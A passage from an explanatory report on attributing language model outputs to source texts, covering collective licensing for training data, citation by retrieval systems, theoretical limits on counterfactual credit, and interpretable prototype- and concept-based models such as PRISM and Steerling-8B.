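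Collective payment avoids these problems because nobody has to determine which work influenced which output. A study for the European Parliament (2025) favours a compulsory licence with a royalty rate set by a regulator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the Parliament itself called in March 2026 for voluntary collective licences and full transparency from AI providers. The legal scholar Matthew Sag doubts, for technical and economic reasons, that the music industry's collective licensing system can work for language model training. Someone would also have to divide the money. A share based on how much text each author supplied is easy to calculate once the corpus is open, but it measures quantity rather than influence.

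### Giving credit at the time of use

Documents that a system looks up while answering are easier to credit. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), published by Creative Commons, argues that missing credit is therefore not inevitable, since such systems can link their statements to the pages they retrieved. However, it cites a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models named no source. These links also credit only the retrieved pages, not the text the model was trained on.

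A strict guarantee of credit is hard to provide even for retrieved documents. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) studies a definition under which a system may leave a document uncredited only if the outputs that don't credit it look almost the same as those the system would produce without the document. Under this definition, fifty interchangeable pages would need no credit, because removing any one of them changes nothing.

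Cohen and Zhang show that credits can satisfy the definition for each token but violate it when combined for the whole output. Suppose a system writes two letters. The first is "a" 10% of the time and "b" 90% of the time, with or without the document. After "b", the system always credits the document, and after "a" it does so half the time. Its uncredited outputs then all begin with "a", although without the document 90% of outputs would begin with "b". Cohen and Zhang also prove that adding such credit to an existing model from the outside can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with output length.

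### Models built to show their sources

Another approach is to design the model so that its predictions are easier to trace. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present PRISM, which builds its predictions from prototypes. A prototype is a list of numbers that training keeps close to the model's internal signals for a group of similar passages. At each position, PRISM compares its summary of the context, *z*, with all the prototypes *p*ᵢ and keeps the most similar ones:

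*z* = *r* + Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, so the scores for the next token are *Wz* = *Wr* + Σ *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ

The weight *a*ᵢ is the similarity between *z* and the prototype, *r* is the remainder that the prototypes don't account for, and *W* is the last layer. Each prototype therefore adds a separate, visible amount to the score of every token. After "The Riverwalk in San", for example, one active prototype favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", in that order. This prototype represents the pattern of place names that follow "San", and is closer to a table of counts than to a citation.

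PRISM's accuracy relative to an ordinary model depends on the corpus. With 1.6 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, it matched the ordinary model's average accuracy on one corpus (48.95% against 48.89%), with slightly higher perplexity. On another, it scored 47.3% against 49.7% and needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. The prototypes increased the number of parameters by 1.7% and slowed training by about 3%.

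In return, attribution became much faster. On a smaller PRISM model trained on children's stories, a ranking took about 1/470 as long as with EK-FAC. The two rankings overlapped substantially, but since EK-FAC is itself an estimate, their overlap doesn't show what retraining would do. PRISM also explains one token at a time, and Ley and colleagues leave attributing whole documents to future work.

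In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute outputs to named concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, which also took part in PRISM, labelled more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts and trained Steerling-8B to build its predictions partly from them. A user can see which concepts contributed to an output, retrieve similar training text, and strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

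The concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The models differ in too many ways for that gap to show how much the concepts reduce performance. The company's comparisons of models with and without concepts are more informative, and they show a small reduction that doesn't grow with scale.

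A readable concept can still mislead people, because its label comes from the annotation system and they may assume the model uses more of the label's meaning than it does.
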